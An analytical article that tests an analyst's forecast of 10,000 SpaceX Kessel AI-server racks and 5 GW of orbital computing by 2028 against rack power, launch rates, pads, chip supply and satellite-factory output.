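The chips won't be easy to get either. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the chips SpaceX needs for its 2027 targets would cost the equivalent of 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, whereas Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16%. SpaceX doesn't expect Terafab to produce chips in volume until about the third quarter of 2028, too late for most of the satellites in Pu's forecast.

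Pu's 720,000 GPUs are about a fifth of what SpaceX would install on the ground in 2027 if it added its 10 GW, so SpaceX could probably buy enough racks to meet the forecast. It would also have to choose to launch them and have enough rockets to do so. If the power plants were finished later than Musk expects, SpaceX could have racks it couldn't power on the ground, which would make satellites much more attractive.

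## November 2026: the Kessel rack and power figures that do not add up to 5 GW

Pu named the Kessel rack in his forecast, posted on 10 November. The first detailed description came on the morning of 11 November, Chinese time, when SemiAnalysis wrote on X that SpaceX was developing a custom server rack called Kessel. Both may have heard about it from the same suppliers, or one may have read the other, so their accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. SemiAnalysis described how SpaceX would build the rack, but the power figures come from Pu.

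### A circuit board in place of the cables

Tom's Hardware reported that Kessel keeps the 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine switch trays of the standard Vera Rubin NVL72, but that SpaceX is changing the wiring between them. In the standard rack, bundles of copper cable connect the GPUs to the switches. The equivalent bundles in Nvidia's older GB200 rack contain more than 5,000 cables. According to IT之家's *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化”* (2026), the fullest account of the SemiAnalysis post, Kessel replaces the bundles with a *midplane*, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that the compute and switch trays plug into back to back.

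When one GPU sends data to another, the signal leaves the tray through a connector and crosses the board along a thin copper track to a switch. It then returns through the board to the second GPU. The board is passive, meaning it has no chips of its own and only carries signals.

Each of the 72 GPUs has to reach all nine switch trays, which makes 648 routes, and each route needs many tracks. Two tracks on the same layer can't cross without touching, so the designers have to spread them over many layers, with copper sheets between them to stop the signals interfering. Kessel's board has 84 layers. A high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026).

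ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, points out that makers of compact "blade" servers have used midplanes for years, usually with holes to let cooling air through. A liquid-cooled rack doesn't need the holes, so the whole board can carry connectors and tracks. Nvidia designed a midplane of this kind for Kyber, a larger rack with 144 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis calls Kessel a miniature Kyber.

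A midplane has clear advantages during a launch. A rocket shakes its cargo hard for several minutes, and nobody can push a loose plug back in afterwards. Vibration could wear through insulation or work a contact loose in any of the thousands of cables that a rigid board replaces. The trays still plug into the board through many connectors, though, and a board this large can bend and strain all of them at once unless the frame holds it stiff. We can't infer from the midplane that SpaceX designed Kessel mainly for orbit, because Nvidia chose the same solution for Kyber, a rack for ordinary data centers.

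### Why the board is hard to make

ServerNews explains that a defect in a single layer can ruin the whole board. If each layer has the same independent chance of being good, then

share of good boards = (chance that one layer is good)^(number of layers)

If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 82% of 20-layer boards would work but only 43% of 84-layer boards. Manufacturers would have to start about 23,000 of the 84-layer boards to get 10,000 good ones. If the chance per layer is 99.9%, the share of good 84-layer boards rises to 92%. Real factories can do better than the formula by inspecting layers before pressing them together, but they can also spoil a board when they press and drill it.

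Signals weaken as they travel through copper tracks, especially at high speeds, and the insulating material around the tracks absorbs some of their energy. SpaceX plans to use M10, a higher grade of this material than the M9 that Nvidia chose for Kyber. This should reduce the losses but will probably cost more.

Kyber's reported delay is a reason for caution. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems making Kyber's midplane had delayed the rack by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia replied only "Our roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Trade analyses describe a Kyber board of nearly a square meter, with gaps between tracks of at most 25 micrometers (about a third of the width of a human hair). Manufacturers also have to keep the tracks' electrical impedance within 5% of its target, because a mismatch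 reflects part of the signal back. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them.

SemiAnalysis thinks Kessel's board will be easier to make because it has 84 layers and Kyber's has 156. But the trade analyses give Kyber 78 layers, half as many. Nvidia may have changed the design, or the two sources may count layers differently. If 78 is the comparable number, Kessel has slightly more layers than Kyber, and its advantage has to come from connecting half as many GPUs. SemiAnalysis leaves open whether this smaller midplane will work in practice. Suppliers have about a year to find out, because Pu expects them to increase output from the second half of 2027.

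Nvidia sells most customers compute boards with the chips already mounted. For Kessel, SpaceX plans to buy the packaged chips from Nvidia and find its own suppliers for most of the other parts. This lets SpaceX choose parts that suit a satellite and perhaps avoid some of Nvidia's markup, but it also makes SpaceX responsible for testing the design and for any faults.

This arrangement could also make Kessel racks unusually easy for an analyst to count, because each rack needs one midplane and presumably only SpaceX would order that board.

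### Racks that may stay on the ground

SpaceX plans to use Kessel both in orbit and in its data centers on the ground, and has many reasons to buy racks it will never launch. In October, Shilov (2026) estimated in *SpaceX reportedly seeking $40 billion debt package for Nvidia AI hardware* that a loan SpaceX was negotiating could pay for about 360,000 Rubin GPUs in 5,000 racks, half as many racks as Pu forecasts. But 張 relays a Financial Times report that the lenders on a $40 billion chip loan, evidently the same one, wanted a guarantee that the chips would not go to orbit. It isn't clear whether SpaceX agreed.

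The lenders' request makes sense because a lender can seize and sell a rack in Tennessee if the borrower stops paying, but can't recover one from orbit. Racks bought on these terms would have to stay on the ground, even if they were well suited to a satellite.

SpaceX is also planning a large data center near its launch site in South Texas. 張 reports that it will contain GPUs "optimized for space" and train an AI model to support Starmind. DIGITIMES's *SpaceX推進太空資料中心 Starbase擬建4.3 GW燃料電池電廠* (2026) describes a 4.3 GW fuel-cell plant planned for Starbase, the company town around the launch site. At 400 kilowatts per rack, the top of Pu's range, 4.3 GW is enough for 10,750 racks, not counting power for cooling, so this one site could use every rack in his forecast. An analyst who saw orders for space-optimized hardware bound for Starbase could easily assume that SpaceX planned to launch it.

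### Pu's figures for one rack

According to EconoTimes, Pu expects each Kessel rack to hold 72 Rubin GPUs and draw an average of 280 kilowatts, with a peak of 350 to 400 kilowatts. Liquid circulating through the rack would carry heat to radiators on the outside of the satellite. SpaceX had described a similar cooling system for AI1 in June. *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Nvidia's space version of the rack also has liquid loops and radiators that unfold in orbit.

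Pu's power figures are much harder to explain. A standard Vera Rubin rack draws at most 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on its setting. Pu's average for Kessel is higher than that maximum, and his peak is 1.5 to 2 times as high. Kessel has the same number of GPUs, CPUs and switch trays as the standard rack, and replacing cables with a passive board wouldn't add 100 kilowatts or more. Divided among 72 GPUs, his figures come to 3.9 kilowatts each on average and 4.9 to 5.6 at peak, compared with a maximum of 2.6 to 3.2 in the standard rack.

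Pu may have estimated Kessel's average power from Kyber's. In 2025 Nvidia expected a full Kyber rack to draw about 600 kilowatts. Kessel has half as many GPUs, and half the power would be 300 kilowatts, close to Pu's average. But Nvidia's figure was for Rubin Ultra, a version of its next GPU with four computing chips in each package. An ordinary Rubin has two, so halving Kyber's power would overestimate Kessel's. This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't account for Pu's peak figure.

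According to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), Musk had already said on 16 July that AI1 would now supply about 250 kilowatts at peak, with help from batteries, and 160 on average. This was meant to let the satellite carry a Rubin NVL72. If so, SpaceX planned to address the gap between AI1 and the standard rack mainly by making the satellite more powerful, and it may hardly need to slow the chips down.

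Basenor's blog is a weak source for satellite specifications because the company sells Tesla accessories, and SpaceX's own Starmind page still listed 120 and 150 kilowatts in August. But Musk's goal of launching 1 GW a year with about 4,500 satellites supports the higher figures. It works out to about 222 kilowatts per satellite, which is well above the listed peak of 150 kilowatts and between the July average and peak.

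Musk also explained why the two July figures differ so much. GPUs that answer users' questions around the clock use about two thirds of their peak power on average, so the panels can supply the average and the batteries the rest. Pu's 280 kilowatts is 70% of 400, a similar ratio. Pu may have reasoned as Musk did but started from a peak 60% higher.

### The totals

For 10,000 racks to use 5 GW, each would have to draw 500 kilowatts:

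5,000,000 kW ÷ 10,000 = 500 kW

That is 25% more than the highest power Pu gave for a rack and 79% more than his average. The table shows how much power 10,000 racks would use under each set of figures, and how many racks it would take to reach 5 GW.

| Basis | Power per rack or satellite | Total for 10,000 | Number needed for 5 GW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI1 as SpaceX lists it, average | 120 kW | 1.2 GW | 41,700 |
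| AI1 as SpaceX lists it, peak | 150 kW | 1.5 GW | 33,300 |
| AI1 as Musk revised it in July, average | 160 kW | 1.6 GW | 31,300 |
| AI1 as Musk revised it in July, peak | 250 kW | 2.5 GW | 20,000 |
| Standard Vera Rubin NVL72, maximum | 190–230 kW | 1.9–2.3 GW | 21,700–26,300 |
| Pu's rack, average | 280 kW | 2.8 GW | 17,900 |
| Pu's rack, peak | 350–400 kW | 3.5–4 GW | 12,500–14,300 |
| Rack that would give 5 GW | 500 kW | 5 GW | 10,000 |

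Pu's peak figures are probably the fairest to use for his total, because they are closest to nameplate capacity. Even at peak, the total falls 1 to 1.5 GW short of 5 GW.

The total falls much further if Pu was right about the number of racks but wrong about their power. With Musk's July figures, 10,000 satellites would supply 1.6 GW on average and 2.5 GW at peak. FUNDA, a research newsletter, assumed an average of 175 kilowatts per satellite, close to Musk's 160.

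### A satellite for 400 kilowatts

A satellite that could run Pu's rack at its peak would be much bigger than AI1. At 25% efficiency, 400 kilowatts takes about 1,180 square meters of solar panels, compared with 440 for 150 kilowatts. A radiator at 57 °C would need about 330 square meters instead of 124, or about 360 if it also had to get rid of heat absorbed from the Earth.

AI1's real panels seem to produce less power than that for their size. At the 250 watts per square meter that Quartz reported, 400 kilowatts would take 1,600 square meters. If SpaceX enlarged AI1 in the same proportions, the height would grow from 20 meters to about 33 and the wingspan from 70 meters to about 114, slightly more than the International Space Station's 109.

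Batteries would allow smaller panels. If they covered all the peaks, the panels would only need to supply the average of 280 kilowatts, which takes about 820 square meters at 25% efficiency or 1,120 at AI1's reported output. The rest of the satellite would also need some power. A smaller radiator would be riskier, because a satellite has no easy way to store the heat from a peak that lasts more than a few minutes.

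Musk's July change is small by comparison. The new average of 160 kilowatts is slightly more than the 150 planned for AI1's panels in June, so SpaceX would have to enlarge the panels a little, and most of the increase in peak power would come from the batteries. SpaceX could build a larger satellite later, but it has not announced one for 400 kilowatts, and Pu's forecast would require thousands of them by the end of 2028.

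### Can the figures be reconciled?

Pu may have counted the electricity that the solar panels generate instead of the power that reaches the computers. Each satellite would then need panels for 500 kilowatts, or 2,000 square meters at AI1's reported output. In constant sunlight, a rack that averages 280 kilowatts would have little need for panels that large. They would make more sense in the 30-degree orbits that SpaceX also requested, where a satellite at 600 kilometers can spend about 37% of each orbit in shadow. Its panels would have to produce about 440 kilowatts in sunlight to supply an average of 280, and battery losses and the other equipment could bring that close to 500.

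This is the most natural way to get 5 GW from Pu's average, but nothing EconoTimes reported from his post suggests he had those orbits in mind. 5 GW of solar panels would still power only 2.8 GW of computing.

Pu may instead have added an allowance for electrical losses and for the satellite's own systems, such as its pumps and lasers. To reach 500 kilowatts, he would have needed to add 25% to his 400-kilowatt peak or 43% to a 350-kilowatt one. In the June design, AI1's panels could produce 150 kilowatts, exactly 25% more than the 120 kilowatts its computers used on average.

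The match is striking, and Pu could have reached his total this way, but the calculation would be wrong because AI1's margin is added to average power, not peak power. Adding the same margin to Pu's average of 280 kilowatts gives 350 kilowatts per satellite and 3.5 GW in total. EconoTimes didn't report any such margin.

The allowance could be larger if it included equipment left idle by chip failures. Forethought estimates that orbital data centers may need about 38% more panels, cooling and other supporting hardware over five years, because nobody can replace their failed chips. Adding 38% to Pu's peak total gives 4.8 to 5.5 GW, a range that includes his forecast of 5 GW. But this extra hardware does no computing, and the need for it builds up over five years, while most of Pu's satellites would be less than a year old at the end of 2028.

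Pu could also have had more than 10,000 racks in mind. Reaching 5 GW would take 12,500 to 14,300 racks at peak power, or about 17,900 at average power. "About 10,000" is a loose number, but 17,900 is too far from it, and even 12,500 is a stretch. If the 10,000 were only the racks launched in 2028, SpaceX would have to launch the other 2,500 to 7,900 in the last few weeks of 2027, right after the first AI1.

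A later generation of chips wouldn't help much either. Each of the 72 GPUs would have to account for 6.9 kilowatts, more than twice as much as in the standard rack. In a mixed fleet, if half the racks drew 400 kilowatts, the other half would have to draw 600. Pu specified Rubin GPUs, and Nvidia has moved away from such power-hungry packages in its plans. Tom's Hardware reported in July that the company had replaced the four-chip Rubin Ultra with a two-chip version. 張 says that later Starmind satellites should use radiation-resistant chips from Terafab, but that factory will start too late to supply most of Pu's fleet.

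Racks on the ground would explain the 5 GW total only if they were in addition to the 10,000 in orbit. If some of the 10,000 stayed on the ground, even less of the computing would be in orbit. The 5 GW also cannot be a forecast for the whole company, because Musk's target for the ground alone is more than twice that by the end of 2027. Pu would have to have added only some of the ground racks to an orbital forecast, but EconoTimes describes all 5 GW as orbital.

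A simple error seems the most likely explanation. Ten thousand racks at 500 kilowatts each make exactly 5 GW. Pu has revised many of his Apple forecasts, and here he may have started with 500 kilowatts per satellite and later lowered the power without changing the total. EconoTimes could also have miscopied a figure or left out an assumption that Pu stated in his post.

Pu could explain the discrepancy by publishing his calculation. Until then, the 10,000 racks are a better test of his forecast than the 5 GW, because observers can count satellites without knowing what kind of power he meant.

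## The launches and factory output the forecast needs

According to EconoTimes, Pu assumes that SpaceX will have four working Starship pads by the end of 2027 and launch twice a week in the second half of that year, and that suppliers will increase output from then into 2028. SpaceX hasn't committed to any of these projections. EconoTimes gave no launch rate for 2028, when nearly all the satellites would have to fly, so we have to work it out from Pu's totals.

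### How much computing one launch carries

The computing power that SpaceX can put in orbit is

power = launches × payload per launch × power per ton

Johnsen said in an interview before the share offering that Starship's payload to low Earth orbit is 100 tons, 张 reported in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*. AI1 supports 70 kilowatts per ton, so a full Starship would carry 7 megawatts of computing, or about 47 satellites of 2.1 tons each.

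If Pu's rate of two launches a week continued from July 2027 to the end of 2028, SpaceX would make 156 launches. If all of them carried only AI1s, SpaceX would have about 7,300 satellites in orbit, with a total of about 1.1 GW. That would be almost three quarters of the 10,000 racks Pu forecasts but less than a quarter of the 5 GW.

Reaching 5 GW would take 714 launches. After 52 in the second half of 2027, that leaves 662 for 2028, or nearly 13 a week. The 2028 total would be roughly twice the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025. SpaceX couldn't jump from two launches a week to 13 at once, and if the rate rose steadily through 2028, it would have to reach about 23 a week by December.

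The table gives the average weekly rate for several totals, assuming 52 launches in 2027. It uses two figures for power per ton, AI1's 70 kilowatts and the 100 kilowatts that SpaceX hopes to exceed in the long run.

| Computing in orbit at the end of 2028 | Launches at 70 kW per ton | Per week in 2028 | Launches at 100 kW per ton | Per week in 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 GW (10,000 AI1s at peak) | 214 | 3.1 | 150 | 1.9 |
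| 2.8 GW (Pu's racks, average) | 400 | 6.7 | 280 | 4.4 |
| 4 GW (Pu's racks, highest peak) | 571 | 10.0 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 5 GW (Pu's total) | 714 | 12.7 | 500 | 8.6 |

Pu's total resembles a roadmap that Musk gave in June. According to 智东西, SpaceX would reach 1 GW by the end of 2027 and then grow about tenfold a year, reaching 10 GW in about two and a half years, which means the end of 2028. If these are yearly launch rates, the satellites launched during 2028 would total 3.9 GW with the rate growing by the same percentage every month, or 5.5 GW with it rising in a straight line. Pu's 5 GW falls between the two.

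Pu may have taken his 5 GW total from Musk's roadmap and his rack count from suppliers, which would explain why the two don't match. This is a guess, but if he relied on the roadmap, the 5 GW isn't independent evidence of what SpaceX can do. At 7 megawatts per launch, 10 GW a year would take about 1,400 launches, or about four a day.

### Why a launch might carry less, or more

The 100-ton figure is probably too high for the orbit SpaceX wants. A rocket launched eastward from South Texas gains about 420 meters per second from the Earth's rotation. A sun-synchronous orbit passes almost over the poles and slightly westward, so a rocket headed there loses that gain and must supply roughly half a kilometer per second more itself, plus somewhat more to climb to 600 kilometers.

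That greatly reduces the payload because the ship and its landing fuel have to reach orbit too. If they weigh around 190 tons together, the payload falls by about a third, based on the rocket equation. At 70 tons per launch, a Starship would carry 4.9 megawatts, and 5 GW would take about 1,020 launches. The satellites could recover part of the loss by climbing the last few hundred kilometers with their own thrusters. SpaceX could also use the 30-degree orbits in its FCC application, which are easier to reach but get less sunlight.

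Starship might also run out of room before it reaches its weight limit. Its cargo bay holds roughly 1,000 cubic meters, or about 21 for each of 47 satellites. Gavin Baker, the investor who interviewed Johnsen, described an ordinary NVL72 rack as about 2.4 meters high, 1 meter wide and 1 to 1.5 meters deep, which is 2.4 to 3.6 cubic meters. AI1's 600 square meters of solar panels would fill another 12 cubic meters if each folded layer takes up 2 centimeters, and a radiator of 136 square meters would add 4 if it is 3 centimeters thick. The total is 18 to 20 cubic meters, without the lasers, the thrusters or the gaps between satellites. The thicknesses are guesses, and thinner panels would save a lot of space, as would the compact rack that Nvidia has since announced.

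Starship's loads so far have been well below its planned maximum. Johnsen said a Starship launch of the new Starlink V3 satellites would add 20 times as much capacity as a Falcon launch does today. A Falcon 9 carries around 27 of the current satellites, and Musk says each V3 is about ten times as capable, so a full Starship should hold about 54 V3s. The first orbital flight was due to carry 26, according to Kite (2026), in *SpaceX preps Starship Flight 14 for historic first orbital test launch Monday*. SpaceX has yet to show that it can launch and deploy a full load, though it may be keeping loads small as a precaution on test flights.

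Power per ton may improve. If Musk's revised AI1 supplies 250 kilowatts at peak and still weighs about 2.1 tons, it provides 117 kilowatts per ton, and Pu's 156 launches would carry 1.8 GW. Larger batteries would probably make it heavier, though. To get 5 GW from 156 launches, SpaceX would need 320 kilowatts per ton, more than four times the original AI1's figure. At that ratio, a satellite for one of Pu's 400-kilowatt racks could weigh no more than 1.25 tons, including the rack.

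### Other cargo, and a late start

The calculation so far assumes that every launch from July 2027 is for Starmind, but Musk has put the first AI1 launch in the fourth quarter of that year. The first 26 launches in Pu's forecast therefore couldn't carry any AI satellites, and the next 26 might carry only a few demonstrators. If large-scale deployment starts in January 2028, two launches a week would put 0.73 GW in orbit by the end of the year. Reaching 5 GW by then would take nearly 14 launches a week throughout the year.

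Starmind also has to share the rocket with SpaceX's other satellites. According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk told analysts in August that Starlink needs about 1,000 V3 satellites before customers notice much improvement, and that he expected to have them around the second quarter of 2027. At 26 per launch, that takes 38 or 39 flights. Wall (2026) reported in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that SpaceX eventually wants 100,000 of the satellites. The new phone satellites planned for 2027 will also need launches.

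Starlink will be hard to postpone because SpaceX has already begun moving it off Falcon 9. In August the company flew its last planned Falcon 9 Starlink mission from Florida, according to WFTV's *SpaceX Ends Falcon 9 Starlink era in Florida* (2026), and shifted those launches to California. Starlink also has millions of paying customers, while Starmind has none in orbit.

NASA also plans to use a version of Starship to dock with its Orion capsule in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. Each ship bound for the Moon has to refuel in orbit, which takes several tanker flights. If Starmind got half of the 156 launches, it would have about 0.55 GW in orbit.

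### Compared with what SpaceX has launched so far

SpaceX's Falcon rockets launched 78 times in the first half of 2026 and carried 1,041 tons. Musk put the current yearly rate at roughly 2,500 tons, compared with about 300 for the rest of the world. At 70 kilowatts per ton, 5 GW of satellites would weigh about 71,000 tons, which would take Falcon nearly 29 years to launch. Even the 1.1 GW estimate is based on launching 15,600 tons in eighteen months, which would take Falcon more than six years. Falcon couldn't make up much of a shortfall, because its entire yearly capacity is only about 175 megawatts of AI1s.

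Two Starship launches a week is less remarkable than the tonnage, since Falcon already flies three times a week. But Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and SpaceX took until 2023 to launch its Falcon rockets about twice a week over a full year. Starship first flew in April 2023, so Pu gives it a little over four years to reach that rate. SpaceX should be faster with Starship because it now has far more money, more experience and a large stock of its own satellites to launch. Starship is much bigger than Falcon, and SpaceX intends to reuse its upper stage, which it never did with Falcon.

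Musk hopes for far more launches in 2027 than Pu assumed. In August he said that "probably a year from now" Starship would be making at least one flight a day. If daily flights began in August 2027 and continued through 2028, and all of them carried AI1s, they would put about 3.6 GW in orbit, less than the 5 GW Pu forecast.

Johnsen's timetable was slower. He expected rapid reuse of the upper stage within "the next few years", according to 张's Chinese transcript, and a tenfold drop in cost per kilogram only after that. He said his engineers want him to make clear how much work is left whenever he calls orbital computing a natural extension of Starlink. He also said that launching a gigawatt a year would be a very big challenge.

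### Starship in December 2026

By early December Starship had flown 15 times, with ten successes and five failures. The current version, V3, made the last four of those flights, all since May. Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and to deploy Starlink satellites, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX's latest Starship test brings Florida launches a step closer* (2026). Musk had told analysts on 4 August that he hoped to launch it at the end of that month, so it was about four weeks late.

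Starship has two stages. The Super Heavy booster lifts it off the pad and turns back within minutes, while the upper stage, Ship, continues to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower so that it can inspect, refuel and fly them again soon. It planned to catch both for the first time on Flight 15, on 13 November, but diverted the booster into the sea for safety (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026). Wall attributed the diversion to a low-fuel alarm. Ship returned the next day, after 22.5 hours in flight, and the tower caught it for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

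The catch removes one of the main doubts about the forecast, because Ship comes back from orbit much faster than the booster and is harder to recover. But SpaceX still has to show that it can fly the same vehicle again quickly. It has caught three boosters, all older versions, the last in March 2025. It flew two of them again, after gaps of about four and seven months, but it has never flown the same Ship twice.

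The time between flights determines how many vehicles SpaceX needs:

vehicles = launches per day × days between flights of the same vehicle

The shortest gap so far between flights of the same booster is 131 days. At that pace, SpaceX would need about 37 boosters in rotation for Pu's rate of two launches a week, and almost 240 for the nearly 13 a week that 5 GW requires. If it could fly each booster again after a week, it would need two for Pu's rate and 13 for 5 GW, plus a few spares. The same formula applies to Ship. If SpaceX couldn't reuse Ship at all, two launches a week would use up 104 Ships a year, each with six engines.

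Both stages of Flight 16 are new, so it will not test reuse. It is due to launch no earlier than 16 December with 26 more Starlink V3s, according to *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026). A launch that day would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet between two Starship flights, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). The previous gap was 46 days.

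SpaceX is speeding up, but Pu has it launching twice a week, or every three and a half days, from the middle of 2027. To get there from a gap of 33 days, it would have to halve the time between launches about every two months from now until July. That isn't impossible, since SpaceX is about to open several pads, but a single accident could ground the rocket for much of that time.

### Pads and permits

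The four pads in Pu's forecast seem to be those in SpaceX's own construction plan. In August Johnsen spoke of activating several pads at Starbase in Texas and at two sites in Florida, Pad 39A and Pad 37. In the earlier interview he had mentioned two towers in South Texas, one in Florida that was nearly finished, and a second Florida tower that would follow within a year. All four could be ready by the end of 2027 if the work goes to plan.

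Launches from Florida are running late, however. In September, Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX stack Starship and Super Heavy for first orbital flight* (2026) showed the rocket for Flight 14 on Pad 2 at Starbase. In October, Wall's *'Things are going super well at 39A'* (2026) put a first launch from 39A perhaps a few months away. SpaceX then planned to fly Flight 16 from there. By 1 December, Lausson's *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (2026) reported that the flight would probably leave from Texas and that a Florida launch might have to wait until February. Six days later a booster was on its way to Florida. A few months' delay at 39A doesn't threaten Pu's assumption for the end of 2027, but it leaves less time to reach two launches a week by July.

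With four pads, two launches a week would give each pad two weeks to prepare, which is comfortable if launches do little damage to the pads. Nearly 13 launches a week would leave each pad a little over two days. In that time, its tower would have to catch two vehicles as well as launch the next ones.

SpaceX also needs regulators' permission for the launches. In environmental reviews in 2025 and early 2026, US agencies considered up to 25 Starship launches a year at Starbase, 44 at Pad 39A and 76 at Pad 37. That is 145 a year, enough for Pu's two a week. But at 7 megawatts per launch, 145 launches would carry only about 1 GW, even if all of them were for Starmind. To make 662 launches in 2028, SpaceX would need regulators to raise the limits more than fourfold, and these reviews often take a year or longer. A friendly government could speed them up, but residents of the Florida coast would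 object to daily sonic booms, and airlines would object to routing flights around the launches.

### Racks and chips

SpaceX's plans for computing on the ground allow a rough estimate of how many racks Nvidia's partners will build in 2027. To add 10 GW that year, SpaceX would need 43,000 to 53,000 standard Vera Rubin racks. It expects a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs. If that means a quarter to a half, Nvidia's total for 2027 would be about 90,000 to 210,000 racks. Pu's 10,000 racks, with 720,000 GPUs, would be 5% to 12% of one year's output.

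The estimate may be too high because it takes SpaceX's target as given. It implies total shipments of three to eight times the 27,300 racks Morgan Stanley estimated for 2025. Musk said in August that memory chips were holding the industry back, with output growing about 20% a year and demand about 200%. At that rate, memory output would grow about 44% in two years. Nvidia has been outbidding other buyers of memory, but it can't increase its own output several times over without taking memory from nearly everyone else.

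If Nvidia falls short, SpaceX will have to choose between orbit and the many ground sites that Knuhtsen and colleagues have identified.

Money is a smaller obstacle. In October, Shilov reported a loan of $40 billion for 5,000 racks, or $8 million per rack, so 10,000 would cost $80 billion. According to 金融界, SpaceX expected to spend $35 to $40 billion on equipment and facilities in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, about half the cost of the racks.

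The schedule is harder to meet than the quantity. Pu expects suppliers to increase output from mid-2027, and the newsletter FUNDA likewise expects a first batch to be finished that December. After a rack leaves the factory, SpaceX has to test it, build it into a satellite, ship it to a pad and wait for a launch. If these steps take three months, the last rack that counts toward the forecast has to arrive by the end of September 2028. Delivering 10,000 racks in the 15 months from July 2027 would require an average of about 670 a month. In 2025, assemblers shipped about 2,300 racks a month to all of Nvidia's customers, so 670 is plausible for one large customer once production of the new design is running smoothly, which it won't be in the first months.

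### The satellite factory

SpaceX plans to build the satellites at Gigasat, a factory in Bastrop, near Austin, where it already makes Starlink's customer terminals. In June Musk showed a plan for more than 11 million square feet of floor space on over 1,000 acres (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*). SpaceX would make solar panels in several of the buildings. It says the factory is under construction and plans to use it to build and deploy "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027". It has not said how many it expects to finish in 2028.

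To build 10,000 satellites during 2028, Gigasat would have to finish an average of about 27 a day. Musk's goal for the end of 2027 is a rate of about 4,500 a year, or 12 a day. If the factory reached that rate on time and then sped up steadily, it would need to be making more than 40 a day by the end of 2028.

SpaceX has unusual experience building satellites in quantity, with thousands of Starlinks made each year. Johnsen described the AI satellite as an enlarged Starlink V3 with a computer and a radiator on top. Its lasers, thrusters and control systems can come from designs that SpaceX already makes in quantity, but the large folding radiator and solar panels on this scale can't. At 600 square meters per satellite, 10,000 AI1s need 6 square kilometers of panels, about six times the planned floor area of Gigasat. The same number of satellites for Pu's 400-kilowatt racks would need 16 square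 kilometers.

The Gigasat factory hasn't opened and will probably be late, and SpaceX could do little to catch up. If Gigasat started six months behind schedule, in mid-2028, it would have to make about 54 satellites a day from its first day to reach 10,000 by the end of the year.

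## After the forecast: a 1 GW estimate, Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy and the FCC's decision

### FUNDA's estimate

The research newsletter FUNDA called roughly 1 GW in operation by the end of 2028 an optimistic case, about a fifth of Pu's forecast. According to EconoTimes, FUNDA also reported that SpaceX had ordered 6,000 racks for 2027, but the order is unconfirmed. FUNDA assumed an average of 175 kilowatts per satellite, which comes to 1.05 GW if SpaceX launches the whole batch.

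| | FUNDA | Pu | Pu ÷ FUNDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racks | 6,000 | 10,000 | 1.67 |
| Average power per rack | 175 kW | 280 kW | 1.60 |
| Racks × average power | 1.05 GW | 2.8 GW | 2.67 |
| Total as stated | 1.05 GW | 5 GW | 4.76 |

Pu forecasts more racks and more power per rack than FUNDA, but his figures multiply to only 2.8 GW. His 5 GW total is 1.79 times that, and this unexplained factor is larger than the factor by which he exceeds FUNDA in either racks or power per rack. If both had used the 160-kilowatt average that Musk reportedly gave in July, FUNDA would have arrived at 0.96 GW and Pu at 1.6 GW.

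FUNDA and Pu may not disagree about the number of racks. The order FUNDA describes covers 2027, while Pu expects suppliers to increase output from the second half of 2027 into 2028. SpaceX could take 6,000 racks in the first year and another 4,000 in the second. If so, the order would partly support Pu's count, although both could easily have heard about it from the same suppliers.

According to FUNDA, *new-product introduction* should end in May 2027, and the factory should turn out the last of the racks in December. New-product introduction is the stage in which a factory builds trial units, fixes faults and sets up the production line. This schedule leaves about seven months to build 6,000 racks, or nearly 860 a month, which is more than a third of what all the assemblers together shipped per month in 2025. That's fast for a new design with an 84-layer circuit board, but a large manufacturer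 could probably manage it if the trial units worked.

Launching them is harder. At 175 kilowatts each, 1 GW requires about 5,700 working satellites, or 95% of the order. If the satellites still weigh 2.1 tons and Starship carries its full 100 tons, launching them would take about 122 flights, or 2.3 a week throughout 2028. With the smaller payload that Starship can probably take to a sun-synchronous orbit, the rate rises to 3.3 a week. Pu's assumption of two launches a week therefore fits FUNDA's total much better than his own.

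FUNDA's case is also optimistic by Musk's standards. If SpaceX reached his goal of about 4,500 satellites a year on time and held that rate through 2028, it would add about 0.8 GW at FUNDA's average power per satellite. To reach 1 GW, it would have to exceed Musk's rate by about 25%.

### Would SpaceX keep the racks for orbit?

The production schedule is a reason to doubt the 1.05 GW estimate. If the last rack is finished in December 2027 and the first AI1 flies no earlier than October, nearly all the racks will be built before SpaceX has learned much from the first satellites. At the $8 million per rack that Shilov's estimate implies, 6,000 racks cost $48 billion. If SpaceX launched them evenly through 2028, the average rack would wait at least six months. By Johnsen's account, new computing on the ground pays for itself in less than a year, so six months in storage would cost SpaceX more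 than half the rack's price in lost income.

Doing this would be odd for a company short of chips. SpaceX would more likely install most of the early racks on the ground and launch newer ones as the satellites became ready. The order could then be real and still result in much less than 1 GW in orbit.

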